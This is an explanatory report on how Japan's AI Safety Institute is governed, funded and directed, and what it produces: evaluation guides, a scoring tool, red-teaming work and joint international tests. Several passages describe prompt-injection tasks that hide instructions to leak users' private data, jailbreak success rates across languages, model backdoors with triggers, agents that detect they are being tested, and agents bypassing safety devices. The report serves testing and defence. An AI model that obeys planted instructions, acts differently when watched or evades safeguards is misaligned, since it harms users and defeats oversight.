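# Japan's AI Strategy Headquarters and the Japan AI Safety Institute

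## How the Institute came about and how the Headquarters directs it

Japan's AI Strategy Headquarters (officially the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters) sets national policy on artificial intelligence. The prime minister chairs it, and every other minister is a member. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is a technical office of about 30 people that writes guidance on AI safety, develops methods for testing AI systems and deals with similar institutes abroad. A 2025 law, the AI Promotion Act, created the Headquarters. The Institute is older and has no founding law. It is an arrangement among a dozen ministries and five public bodies, with its office inside one of the five, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA).

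### The Institute before the Headquarters

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Institute on 21 December 2023, at the close of a meeting of the AI Strategy Council, a government advisory panel of professors, company heads and a lawyer. According to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the 7th AI Strategy Council* (2023), he said that international concern about AI safety was rising, that Britain and the United States had created research bodies for it, and that Japan needed an organisation that could work with them on evaluation methods and technical standards. Japan had also spent that year leading the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort to agree rules for advanced AI, and would have been in an awkward position without anyone to send to the technical meetings.

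Kishida wanted the Institute to open in January 2024, and it opened on 14 February. *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), lists its provisional tasks as research on standards for safety evaluation, research on how to carry out evaluations, and cooperation with foreign institutes. The list does not include licensing or enforcement. In July 2024, the Institute's deputy director, Kenji Hiramoto, gave a talk to a business audience titled *On AI and Regulation* (2024). Its title slide carried a disclaimer that the Institute is not in charge of regulation.

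The Institute's first director, Akiko Murakami, told the first meeting of the ministries involved, on 29 February 2024, that she would run the Institute while remaining chief digital officer of the insurer Sompo Japan. According to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the First AISI Liaison Conference* (2024), she said she had researched natural-language processing at an IT company (IBM Japan), then moved into software development and later to Sompo, so she had been a researcher, a developer and a user of AI. She has since become group chief data officer of the parent company, Sompo Holdings. The Institute's overview of July 2026 lists her in both that post and the directorship.

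The Institute's director also holds a senior job at Sompo, a company that uses AI, which is unusual for a body that the Cabinet Office describes as a neutral third party. The conflict of interest looks mild as long as the Institute only publishes voluntary guidance. It would become more serious if the Institute began to judge particular products that Sompo or its competitors buy.

Murakami also contributed to the law that created the Headquarters. In July 2024 the government formed a study group under the AI Strategy Council to consider whether Japan needed AI legislation. Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor, chaired both panels, and Murakami was deputy chair of the study group. The AI Strategy Council and the AI study group published their joint conclusions on 4 February 2025 in their *Interim Report* (2025).

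The panels recommended against broad regulation, although they had survey evidence that 77% of people in Japan thought AI needed regulation and only 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use. They argued that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that new rules could make them hold back from research and new services more than the rules required. They concluded that binding law should cover only what companies could not be expected to handle voluntarily.

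The panels wanted stronger central command of AI policy because they thought AI could go from laboratory to product so quickly that research, development and use overlap, and separate ministries could not each look after one stage. Japan already had a council of all ministers for innovation policy, under the chief cabinet secretary, with the AI Strategy Council beneath it. The panels wanted a command body for AI with a statutory basis, so that its authority to ask other agencies for cooperation would be clear. They expected the Institute to support that body with surveys, analysis and public information.

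### What the Act gives the Headquarters

The AI Promotion Act took partial effect on 4 June 2025 and full effect on 1 September. The provisions on the Headquarters came into force on the second date, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the Act. By then the Institute had been operating for a year and a half.

The Act, in the English version published by Japanese Law Translation (2025), places the Headquarters under the Cabinet, with the prime minister as chair. The chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputy chairs, and all other ministers are members. The Headquarters drafts the Basic Plan, the government's overall plan for AI, and promotes its implementation. It also plans and coordinates other important AI measures. The prime minister submits the draft plan to the Cabinet for a decision and publishes the result. Any later revision follows the same process.

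The Headquarters and the cabinet consist of the same people, so the cabinet's approval is not much of an independent check. The Cabinet Office, the ministry-level organisation that supports the prime minister, handles the Headquarters' affairs under Article 26 and does the detailed work. The cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan on 23 December 2025.

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to giving the government power over companies. It directs the national government to gather information on AI development and use, analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and work out countermeasures. Based on the results, the government gives guidance, advice and information to research bodies, businesses and others, or takes "other necessary measures". Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with government measures, which is firmer than the duty to "endeavor" that applies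 to research institutions and ordinary citizens. The Act contains no fines or other penalties, even for businesses that refuse to cooperate.

The study group had defended this design in advance, arguing that a law without penalties still has some effect because companies respond to statutory duties. That seems plausible for Japanese companies with a reputation to protect at home, but less so for foreign developers, who supply much of the generative AI that people in Japan use. The study group acknowledged that these developers' cooperation is harder to obtain.

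The Act does not mention the Institute. Article 16 assigns investigating and advising to the national government as a whole. Article 25 lets the Headquarters request documents, explanations and other help from ministries, local governments and incorporated administrative agencies, a class of public body that includes IPA. The Headquarters can therefore ask the head of IPA for help, but the Act gives it no express authority over the office inside IPA that does the safety work. The Institute's annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), lists technical support for Article 16 investigations among the Institute's future activities. That role rests on government planning, so a later government could drop it without amending the Act.

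### From the prime minister to the secretariat

In practice, instructions about the Institute start at the Headquarters and go first to ministers. On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told a meeting of the Headquarters that the Institute needed drastic strengthening, and she gave the task to the minister for AI strategy and the METI minister. Takaichi had known the Institute from its beginnings. As minister for science and technology policy, she opened the meeting of 29 February 2024 and asked the ministries to provide the Institute with staff as well as cooperation.

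The Headquarters created the AI Strategy Promotion Council, the next level below it, on 12 September 2025. The minister for AI strategy chairs the Council. The Headquarters' *On Convening the AI Strategy Promotion Council* (2025) lists senior officials from across the government as members, including officials from the Imperial Household Agency and the casino regulator. The Council discusses AI policy in general, and the Institute is one of many topics it covers.

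Under the minister, the Cabinet Office's AI policy office handles the daily work. It is part of the Cabinet Office's secretariat for science, technology and innovation. The office wrote *Direction for Strengthening AISI's Functions* (2026), a draft plan for the Institute that went to the council's working-level group on 7 April 2026. From mid-February 2026, ministries were also asked to second officials to the Institute, which gets part of its staff through these temporary postings.

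The Institute also has its own inter-ministry meeting, the liaison conference, which predates the Headquarters. Its members are mostly senior officials at or near bureau-chief level, together with the heads of the five public bodies and the Institute's director. Under the Cabinet Office's *Terms of the AISI Liaison Conference* (2024), they discuss government policy on AI safety, and the Cabinet Office's innovation secretariat runs the meeting. The conference passes the government's policy to the Institute, which reports back on its plans and results. In the founding paper, *Future Activities of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), the Cabinet Office expected two or three meetings a year. The third took place in March 2025.

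METI and the Digital Agency, the body in charge of the government's own digital services, formally supervise IPA, and IPA houses the Institute's secretariat. (The Institute's more recent English material calls IPA the Innovation Platform Agency.) The Cabinet Office leads in deciding what the government wants from the Institute but does not supervise the agency that has to deliver it. This mismatch led to a proposal to make the Cabinet Office a co-overseer.

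A steering committee chaired by Murakami is responsible for projects. The Institute's *Terms of the AISI Steering Committee* (2025) provide for the committee to meet about once a month and for a smaller group, which includes secretariat staff and officials from the Cabinet Office, METI and the communications and education ministries, to meet about once a week. The full committee has 20 ministry and agency officials, most of them heads of divisions or the equivalent, plus five representatives of IPA and the research bodies. In January 2026 the secretariat had 20 dedicated staff, or roughly one for each supervising official. When an issue needs settling between ministries, the secretariat has to ask the Cabinet Office for help.

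The Institute's funding is harder to trace than its instructions. In January 2025 METI submitted a plan for work in the Institute's field, *Research, Analysis and Dissemination Project for Ensuring AI Safety* (2025), under BRIDGE, a Cabinet Office programme that helps put research results into practical use. The funds came from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, which the government passes during the year to add to the main budget, with no guarantee of repeating it. The Cabinet Office put the Institute's own budget from that source at ¥380 million, about $2.5 million at the exchange rate it used for the American institute. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office still listed stable funding for the Institute as a matter for study.

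The secretariat's staff belong to IPA or are on loan to it. The Institute's secretariat (2026) reported in January 2026 that it had 20 dedicated staff, and that IPA employees who also hold other posts brought the total to just over 30. Only three ministries had seconded anyone. The secretariat also wanted to offer recruits from the private sector stable jobs instead of fixed-term contracts. A few months later the Cabinet Office counted 31 people, some of them shared with IPA or with RIKEN, a national research institute.

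Published counts of the participating ministries vary, partly because the group grew and partly because officials count differently. METI named nine in February 2024. The Cabinet Office named ten that month because it listed the National Security Secretariat and the national cybersecurity centre separately, while METI counted them together under their parent, the Cabinet Secretariat. The health, agriculture and land ministries had joined by March 2025. Since April 2025, the Institute has reported 12 ministries and agencies and five other bodies, including in its July 2026 overview. The five are IPA and four research organisations: RIKEN, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST).

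### The Institute's "special situation"

In its annual report for 2025, the Institute describes this arrangement as its "unique" or "special" situation and compares it with those of its foreign counterparts. Britain put its institute inside a ministry, so one organisation decides both policy and technical matters. The European Commission has a single team that applies its AI law and promotes the use of AI. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and the ministries issue policies and directives, and the Institute then carries out studies and works on standards.

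There is a reasonable case for spreading the work this widely. The Institute's definition of AI safety covers privacy, fairness, security and transparency as well as physical harm, and no single ministry is responsible for all of these. Companies that come to the Institute for advice often ask about personal data or copyright, and these questions cannot be resolved by better testing. The Institute also sees being part of a government agency as an advantage, because it can promote national policy directly.

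The Institute lists difficulties that make that advantage look small. It calls itself a "virtual organization", and it has to operate under the different rules for handling information and the different computer environments of its participating bodies. It says its layers of governance make it difficult "to respond flexibly and promptly" in a field where products change monthly or quarterly. AI specialists are scarce in Japan and elsewhere, and limits on civil servants' pay make them even harder to hire. The founding paper also requires the Institute to consult the ministries on its position before working with foreign institutes and to report back quickly afterwards.

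The Cabinet Office wrote in April 2026 that Japan's national research institutes have expertise in AI safety, but that the Institute has not become their command post and merely uses what its partners produce. In one of its examples, NII built a dataset for making the output of Japanese-language models safer, and the Institute supplied it to other countries under its own name. The Cabinet Office attributed the Institute's weaknesses to a shortage of staff and money, which is probably only part of the explanation. The Institute works with NICT, RIKEN, NII and AIST through partnership agreements that provide for joint research, advice and shared publicity. A larger budget would not by itself give it the authority to tell any of them what to work on.

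## What the Institute produces and what it cannot yet test

The Institute mostly produces voluntary guidance for companies that want to check their own AI systems. This guidance builds on the *AI Guidelines for Business*, a code that METI and the communications ministry publish for companies that develop, supply or use AI. The Institute helps METI run the study group that revises the code. Its own documents give more detail on how to test a system, attack it, manage its data and respond when it fails.

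### The guide to evaluation perspectives

Most of the Institute's other documents depend on its guide to evaluation perspectives on AI safety. The Institute published the guide in September 2024, added test items for systems that handle images in March 2025, and extended it to AI agents in July 2026. The guide defines an agent as a system that contains at least one large language model (the kind behind chatbots) and plans and takes actions by itself. It is written for managers who build or supply AI systems and the executives responsible for them.

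The original guide lists ten "perspectives" from which to examine a system: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness (whether the system stays stable when it receives odd or hostile input), data quality, and verifiability (whether anyone can reconstruct how the system was built and what it did). For each, the guide gives examples of risks and of things to test. The Institute took the perspectives from the Japanese code and from American, British and Singaporean documents, so a company that already follows foreign guidance should find little unfamiliar.

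For the 2026 revision, the Institute collected more than 200 risk descriptions from 34 documents about agents, then sorted them by the part of the system involved and by their impact. It concluded that preventive measures, such as limiting an agent's permissions, would not prevent some problems. It therefore added an eleventh perspective, "observation and control", under which a company should be able to see what an agent is doing and a person should be able to stop it. The test items include detecting unauthorised changes to an agent's memory and noticing when an agent has drifted from the user's goal during a long run. If the agent operates machinery, the company should also check that the agent cannot bypass the safety devices.

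The Institute suggests that companies record an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes as it works. It acknowledges that some people oppose this on safety grounds and proposes, as a compromise, that companies encrypt the text and decrypt it only after something has gone wrong.

This approach is weakest where it relies on a person to step in. Elsewhere in the same guide, the Institute warns that agents may give human supervisors more to watch than they can keep up with, so a company could press a working stop button too late.

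The guide also leaves out most effects on society, because experts still disagree about how to evaluate them. It covers harm to users and to the outside systems that an AI system interacts with.

### From a risk to a judgement

The English edition of the Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), for example, bases its "Control of Toxic Output" perspective on two risks: offensive text could cause a user psychological harm, and someone could deliberately use the system to obtain dangerous information. The 2026 edition adds that an agent could do more damage than a chatbot because it can carry out several steps with outside tools. Groups of agents could also amplify a discriminatory judgement as they pass it back and forth.

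The test items follow from these risks. The tester enters prompts that contain harmful material, such as information useful for cyberattacks, terrorism or chemical and biological weapons, or that are likely to draw it out. The system should refuse or leave the material out. The tester also measures how toxic the output is. If the system accepts images, the tester tries combinations of text and images that look harmless separately but are harmful together. An agent should be able to detect and block harmful information in its exchanges with other systems.

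The guide sets no limit on the number of failures and no threshold for toxicity scores. In September 2025 the Institute released a free, open-source evaluation tool that scores AI systems on these tests. Contractors including the electronics company NEC built it. The Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Report* (2026) describes how it works. The tool comes with 258 questions for automatic testing and a checklist of 92 questions for people to answer about matters that automatic tests can't assess, such as how the company runs the system and who is accountable for it.

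Suppose a company wants to test a customer-service chatbot. The tool sends the chatbot many questions, perhaps including one about making a nerve agent. Each question comes with a description of how a safe system should respond, which for the nerve agent question would be to refuse. Another AI model grades each reply against that description. The tool weights the results, combines them with the checklist answers and produces a score for each of the ten original perspectives.

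If the score on toxic output rises after the company adds a filter, the filter has probably helped. The Institute mainly intends the scores for this kind of before-and-after comparison. It has set no pass mark because the level of safety a system needs depends on its purpose. The company still decides whether the chatbot is safe enough to release.

### What companies thought of the tool

The Institute asked a group of companies to try the tool and meet monthly from October 2025 to March 2026. Members included NTT, Fujitsu, Microsoft and the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks, as well as NEC, which had helped to build the tool. They told the Institute that clear general guidance should come before new features. They did not know how much testing would satisfy customers, auditors or their own managers, and they could not judge this from the tool's score because it had no pass mark. Safety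 testing is also hard to justify inside a company because nobody sees the problems it prevents.

Some members wanted an absolute standard. The Institute treats this as a question for the medium to long term, since someone would have to justify the thresholds and persuade the public to accept them. Members also proposed separating failures that are unacceptable in any system from those whose importance depends on how the system is used. This looks easier and more urgent than setting an absolute standard. Users cannot change the weights of the tool's built-in questions. A chatbot's good answers elsewhere could presumably offset one dangerous answer about weapons.

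The companies also found technical limits:

- An AI model can answer the same question differently each time, so one attempt per question may mislead. The AI model that grades the answers has biases of its own. Members suggested repeating the questions and using several graders.
- Single questions miss attacks that an adversary builds up over several turns of conversation.
- The tool handles only text, and examines only what goes into a system and what comes out. When a chatbot combines a model with a search engine and company databases, the score does not show which part caused a failure.

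The last of these matters more as companies adopt agents. The Institute's guide has covered agents since July 2026, but the tool the companies reviewed was for systems that exchange text with a user. As of April 2026, the Institute planned to work out specific improvements from fiscal 2026 onwards and had not committed to any of the members' suggestions.

The Institute also interviewed four outside experts, most of them in law. One idea from the interviews was that a company might eventually use its test results to show that it had taken reasonable care. That would give companies a much better reason to test. It would also make the tool's flaws more serious, because a company could cite a good score after an accident that the tool could not have predicted.

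### Attacks, data and incidents

Red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, can find problems that a fixed list of questions misses. In September 2024 the Institute published a guide to it for developers and suppliers who want to check their defences. Its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides the work into planning and preparation, designing and carrying out attacks, and reporting the results with a plan for improvement.

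The 2025 edition also has a worked example, in which testers attacked a prototype that uses retrieval-augmented generation, a common design that looks up documents before answering. The Institute published the detailed procedure and the documents from the exercise. The example is probably the most useful part for a company that has never done red teaming, because the company can copy the paperwork as well as the method. The Institute has also published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, drawn from the research literature. The communications ministry used the catalogue as reference material for its panel on AI security.

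Following the guide still takes skilled people. Members of the tool's task force said companies offering AI services often lack the staff and budget to keep up with new attacks, write tests for them, fix what they find and test again. They wanted public bodies to provide test data, especially in Japanese, and a place to share information about attacks. They also recognised that attackers might exploit what companies shared.

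The data-quality guidebook, which reached version 1.01 in December 2025, covers the data that AI systems learn from and consult. The Institute wrote it to help organisations keep that data reliable over time. It supports the data-quality perspective in the evaluation guide, whose test items include whether data are accurate, whether they are skewed by race or sex, whether they contain personal or copyrighted material, and whether the company can trace their origin. A company that trains its own model can check all of this, but one that builds on somebody else's model can usually check only its own documents and not the original training data.

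In January 2026 the Institute published an "approach book" on responding to AI incidents. Its framework, the AI Incident Response System, focuses on limiting the damage when prevention fails. It covers the whole supply chain, because a fault in a model can affect every company that has built a product on it. In slides on incident response, Kazuaki Nimura, a chief researcher who works on security and technology at the Institute, illustrates why prevention is not enough for agents. He describes agents as capable of tasks of around ten hours, and puts the rate at which prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions in the material an AI system reads) gets past defences at 1% to 33%.

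The approach book helps a company organise its own response to an AI incident. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office's list of future work still included a joint system through which the government and companies could handle a serious incident.

### Standards and certification

The Institute also works on international standards, which can matter more to businesses than its guides because customers may require them in contracts. The main one is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation follows to control its use of AI. A certificate shows that an auditor has examined those procedures, but not that a particular chatbot or robot is safe.

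Institute staff advise on the technical content of the wider ISO/IEC 42000 series and serve as secretaries for the Japanese committee that takes part in the international negotiations. In fiscal 2024, they worked on JIS Q 42001, the Japanese national version of ISO/IEC 42001. The following year, they chaired the committees that drafted Japanese versions of ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, on the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Each committee met six times. National versions give Japanese companies and auditors an agreed text in Japanese. ISO/IEC 42006 is particularly important because certificates are unreliable if the certifiers are not competent.

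Certification of AI systems themselves is much less advanced. International committees are still writing ISO/IEC 42007, a general framework for assessing whether an AI system meets requirements. The Institute has formed an expert committee with people from certification and standards organisations, and chosen teamwork between humans and machines as its test case. Its staff consulted the German accreditation body, the French standards body and officials drafting standards for the European Union's AI law. A joint study with Kyoto University examined whether certification could serve as evidence that a law on AI is working.

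The Institute's work so far is preparatory. In a January 2026 plan, it assigned itself the main technical responsibility for benchmarks, the standard tests an assessor would use to measure a system, and only a supporting role in certification. A certification scheme would need thresholds for deciding whether a product passes, and the Institute has left these out of its guide and tool.

### Healthcare, robotics and the benchmark project

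General guidance is of limited help to a hospital or a robot maker, and all four experts the Institute interviewed about the tool favoured tests for particular uses. In March 2025 the Institute set up a working group to develop such tests with industry. More than 30 organisations joined its four subgroups. One covers healthcare and another covers robotics. The other two cover data quality and conformity assessment (checking products or organisations against a standard) and are meant to serve every sector.

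The subgroups chose practical cases, ran trials and reported on them twice during fiscal 2025. On 23 July 2026, the Institute published the robotics subgroup's own guide on what to examine when evaluating the safety of AI in robots. The healthcare subgroup had reported on its trials by March 2026, but a month later the Cabinet Office said a healthcare guide was still to be written.

The benchmark project, "Building AI Safety Benchmarks with All Japan/One Team", began in October 2025. It brings organisations together to write shared tests from the developer's point of view, with subcommittees for usage scenarios, types of content and countermeasures. The subcommittees spent their first six months on design principles and sample data. The Institute's July 2026 overview presents six main outputs, all guides or guidelines, and no finished benchmark.

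This is slow by the standards of the field, probably because agreement among dozens of companies takes time. Companies are more likely to use tests they helped write, but they may also write tests that their own products can pass, which is a good reason for the Institute to be able to run its own tests.

### The Cabinet Office's assessment

In April 2026, the Cabinet Office concluded that the Institute lacked the research staff and resources to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. Foreign institutes, it said, had dedicated test facilities and computing and examined frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) before release. The Institute relied on the national research institutes, which it did not direct. It had also begun to pay contractors, and had published under its own name the evaluation tool they built.

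The most serious gap was in security. The Institute did not test whether a model might malfunction deliberately or steer its users' political and social views, and it did not look for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The 258 questions in the evaluation tool would reveal one only if a question contained the trigger. Looking inside the model might help, but the tool cannot do that, and its task force considered such methods technically difficult and a longer-term matter.

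The Institute has published guides for companies and the results of a red-teaming trial on a working prototype, and it has taken part in joint tests with foreign institutes. The Cabinet Office slightly understated this work when it said that a lack of people and money had left the Institute producing only guides. Still, the trial and joint tests do not amount to an independent capacity to examine a new model.

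The Institute does not really dispute the facts. In its March 2026 annual report, it listed in-house evaluation as a future task and wrote that Japan needed to explore working with companies on safety assessments. The disagreement is more about what the Institute is for. In January it had described its role as supporting public and private efforts to promote the safe use of AI. It proposed a "Japan model", in which government and industry would write benchmarks together and the government would be able to run them.

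A good argument for putting guidance first is that many Japanese companies build products on foreign models, and helping them do so carefully may prevent more everyday harm than repeating tests that British or American officials have already run. The argument is much weaker for backdoors and deliberate manipulation, because a government that cannot check for these has to rely on the developer or another government, and either may have reasons not to tell it everything.

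By the time of the April assessment, the government had set aside money for a test environment in a supplementary budget. After the assessment, the Institute published the agent edition of its evaluation guide and the robotics guide, both of which set out what others should test. Its July overview covers guides, working groups and international meetings, but contains no test results for any particular model.

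## The Institute's work with foreign institutes and AI companies

Much of the Institute's cooperation with similar bodies abroad takes place through a network of ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States started the network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. According to the Institute's July 2026 overview, the members hold technical workshops, bilateral meetings and directors' meetings. They have also tested AI models together.

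The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but two of its most important members dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's body became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In an October interview for *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025), Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, said that Britain would take over the network's leadership and that cooperation remained strong despite changes in American policy.

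In San Diego in December 2025, the members agreed to rename the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain now coordinates. The name probably makes membership easier to defend in Washington, and it describes the work fairly well, since the members have concentrated on how to test models. In February 2026 they published a document on where they agree about evaluation and which questions remain open. According to the Institute, one point of agreement was that an evaluation should have a clear purpose, which is a modest result after five meetings.

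The Cabinet Office counts leading the network's joint-testing track among the Institute's main achievements. That description matches one of the three joint exercises the network had published by October 2026. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which classifies each member's role from the published reports, lists Japan as co-leader of a multilingual test in early 2025. Japan had a supporting role in a test of AI agents published in July 2025. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in the November 2024 pilot, and the report does not name the other members who contributed.

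### The multilingual test

Developers do much of their safety work in English, so the institutes wanted to know whether a model's safeguards also work in other languages. They tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Farsi and Kiswahili. The full set had about 700 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. A third AI model judged whether each reply was acceptable. People fluent in the language then judged the same replies, and their verdict counted over the model's.

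*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's. It does not identify which model was which. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, with the largest weakness in jailbreaking.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan ran its own in Japanese. The Japanese team found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. Both models are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products, but the gap between the languages is still a good reason to test new models in Japanese.

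The test also showed that an AI judge can be unreliable. The AI judge disagreed with human judges on 18.9% of the Japanese replies, the highest rate of any language. Often the model opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, the user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted this reply because of the warning, but the human judge thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

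The Japanese team published a more detailed count for 400 replies from each model. People found 81 of the first model's replies and 30 of the second's unacceptable. The AI judge caught 41 and 11 of these, respectively, and never rejected a reply that people had accepted. The team concluded that the judge showed promise as a screening tool, which seems generous, since it missed more than half of the unacceptable replies across the two models.

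This matters for the Institute's own evaluation tool, which also uses an AI model to grade replies. A newer model may well grade better, but a company should compare its grades with those of human judges in Japanese before trusting a good score.

The test had other weaknesses. Most results came from a single run, and the human judges could see which model had written each reply and what the AI judge had decided. Some models kept answering Japanese questions in English. The Japanese team found that 62% of outputs in one part of the test were in English, so the results for Japanese partly measure how models behave when they switch languages.

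### The dataset from NII

Japan's main contribution to the joint test's material was AnswerCarefully, a dataset of questions that a model should handle with care. A research centre at NII built it, and the Japanese team translated it into ten languages. The test used 48 of its prompts, all on private or sensitive information. The team also translated the test's other two datasets into Japanese.

The Cabinet Office complained that the Institute gave NII's work to other countries under the Institute's own name, probably referring to the AnswerCarefully dataset. The complaint is weak as a claim about credit, because the joint report names NII as the developer, and Satoshi Sekine, who took part in the test, works at NII and is also a deputy director of the Institute. It is stronger as a claim that the Institute depends on other organisations, because the Institute's best-known technical contribution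 abroad began as another organisation's research.

### The agent test

The next exercise tested models as agents with simulated tools, such as email and payment systems. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The fraud and leak tests covered nine languages, with 156 tasks in each.

Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions, for example to send the user's private data to a stranger. In a third group, the agent could make a careless mistake, such as posting a batch of messages when one contained a password.

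*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. Agents failed for doing something dangerous, but also for refusing harmless tasks and, in some cases, for being unable to use the tools. In English, they failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The low pass rates therefore reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour. A more capable agent could score better without being more cautious, and could do more damage when it complied with a harmful request.

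Two AI judges assessed the agents this time. One judge's ratings differed from people's in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23% to 41%. Where they differed, the judges' ratings were usually too lenient. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation. The researchers recommended more realistic tasks and tools, and closer attention to the steps an agent takes as well as the outcome. They also found that translating a test for agents is much harder than translating questions, because a name changed in a task must also be changed in the software the agent uses.

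Japan translated the tasks, judged and analysed the Japanese results, and helped Australia and South Korea check the English judgements. After the multilingual test, the Japanese team had suggested hiding the AI judge's verdicts from the human judges. In the agent test, the organisers kept the AI verdicts off the main judging sheet, though people could still consult them.

Adan and colleagues found no record of Japan running models in the agent test, whereas Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office all ran them. The record may be incomplete, and Japan may have chosen not to run any. But on the published evidence, Japan's claim to lead joint testing rests on work it finished in early 2025.

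### Work with individual countries

Outside the network's tests, the Institute has worked closely with Singapore. It regularly joins Singapore's red-teaming challenge, and in January 2026 it invited Japanese security companies to take part. It also teaches on training programmes run by Japan's development agency, including one with a cybersecurity centre for Southeast Asia.

The agreement with the United States is limited. The Cabinet Office's *Response to the Proposals of the LDP's AI and Web3 Subcommittee*, from early 2026, summarizes CAISI's work, including American memoranda with Japan and South Korea whose stated purpose is to promote work such as developing industry standards. The summary does not mention joint testing of unreleased models. The Institute has also compared Japan's AI guidelines with American ones, which helps companies that have to follow both.

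Contact with South Korea has grown during 2026. The two countries' foreign ministries held their first working-level meeting on AI in Tokyo on 5 February, according to the South Korean ministry's *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries' AI Working Level Meeting Held* (2026). The two safety institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October, with 30 participants.

On the first day, South Korea presented its policy research and model evaluation work, and Japan presented its trials in areas such as healthcare and robotics. The second day dealt with testing across languages and cultures. Japan described JAI-Trust, its project to build safety and security benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. The project has eight groups, on subjects including bias, disinformation, jailbreaking and agents. South Korea presented its work on red teaming with several kinds of input, such as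 images and sound. This was probably useful to Japan, because the detailed example in its red-teaming guide covers a text-based system.

The two countries have a practical reason to cooperate. In the multilingual test, Japanese and Korean were among the languages in which at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. However, the Institute's announcement of the workshop mentioned no signed agreement or plan for a joint project.

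### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

The Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, on 29 October 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Prime Minister Takaichi the same day. The Cabinet Office lists three areas of cooperation:

- sharing information and good practice on evaluating AI models
- developing tools and benchmarks to assess models' capabilities and risks
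- exchanging views on trends in AI and future technology

None of these gives the Institute access to models before release. The Institute's *MOC Concluded with Anthropic* (2025) describes an agreement to share methods that companies can use to evaluate models, not to let the Institute evaluate Anthropic's models. The American institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were much stronger. They gave it access to new models before and after public release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*.

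A memorandum with OpenAI followed on 29 May 2026. The Institute's *MOC Concluded with OpenAI* (2026) adds cybersecurity and industry-specific safety testing to the subjects for discussion. Its language is, if anything, more tentative, since the two sides agreed to "explore opportunities for cooperation". It does not mention early access either. MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026) reported that South Korea's institute signed a similar agreement a few weeks later, so Japan's relationship with OpenAI is not exclusive.

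The Institute's list of international activities up to mid-October 2026 contains no agreement with any other developer, including Google. In December 2025, a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had urged the government to pursue agreements with the world's main developers. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office proposed that the Institute evaluate new products from companies that had signed memoranda. The companies would have to make a further promise, at least if the Institute wanted the products before their release.

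### Who decides on early access

Even Britain's institute, which regularly tests models before release, depends on developers' goodwill. It has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They also describe how fragile the arrangement proved in September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Britain regained access after 17 days.

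In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said his government had worked closely with the US government to keep early access to US AI models. He also said Britain's institute had received access to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which was not public at the time because of safety concerns, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

The reported request concerned Britain, so any implication for Japan is an inference. It suggests that a developer's consent may not be enough. Japan's two memoranda are with the same companies the White House approached, so a stronger agreement with either could run into the same obstacle. Japan would probably also need an understanding with the American government, and its published memorandum on standards does not appear to be one.

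Japan would also have to offer something in return. Britain could point to dozens of vulnerabilities its institute had found in models before release. Japan's best offer is probably testing in Japanese, where the joint exercise found weaknesses that English tests would have missed. The offer would be more persuasive if the Institute could run these tests quickly and keep the results secure.

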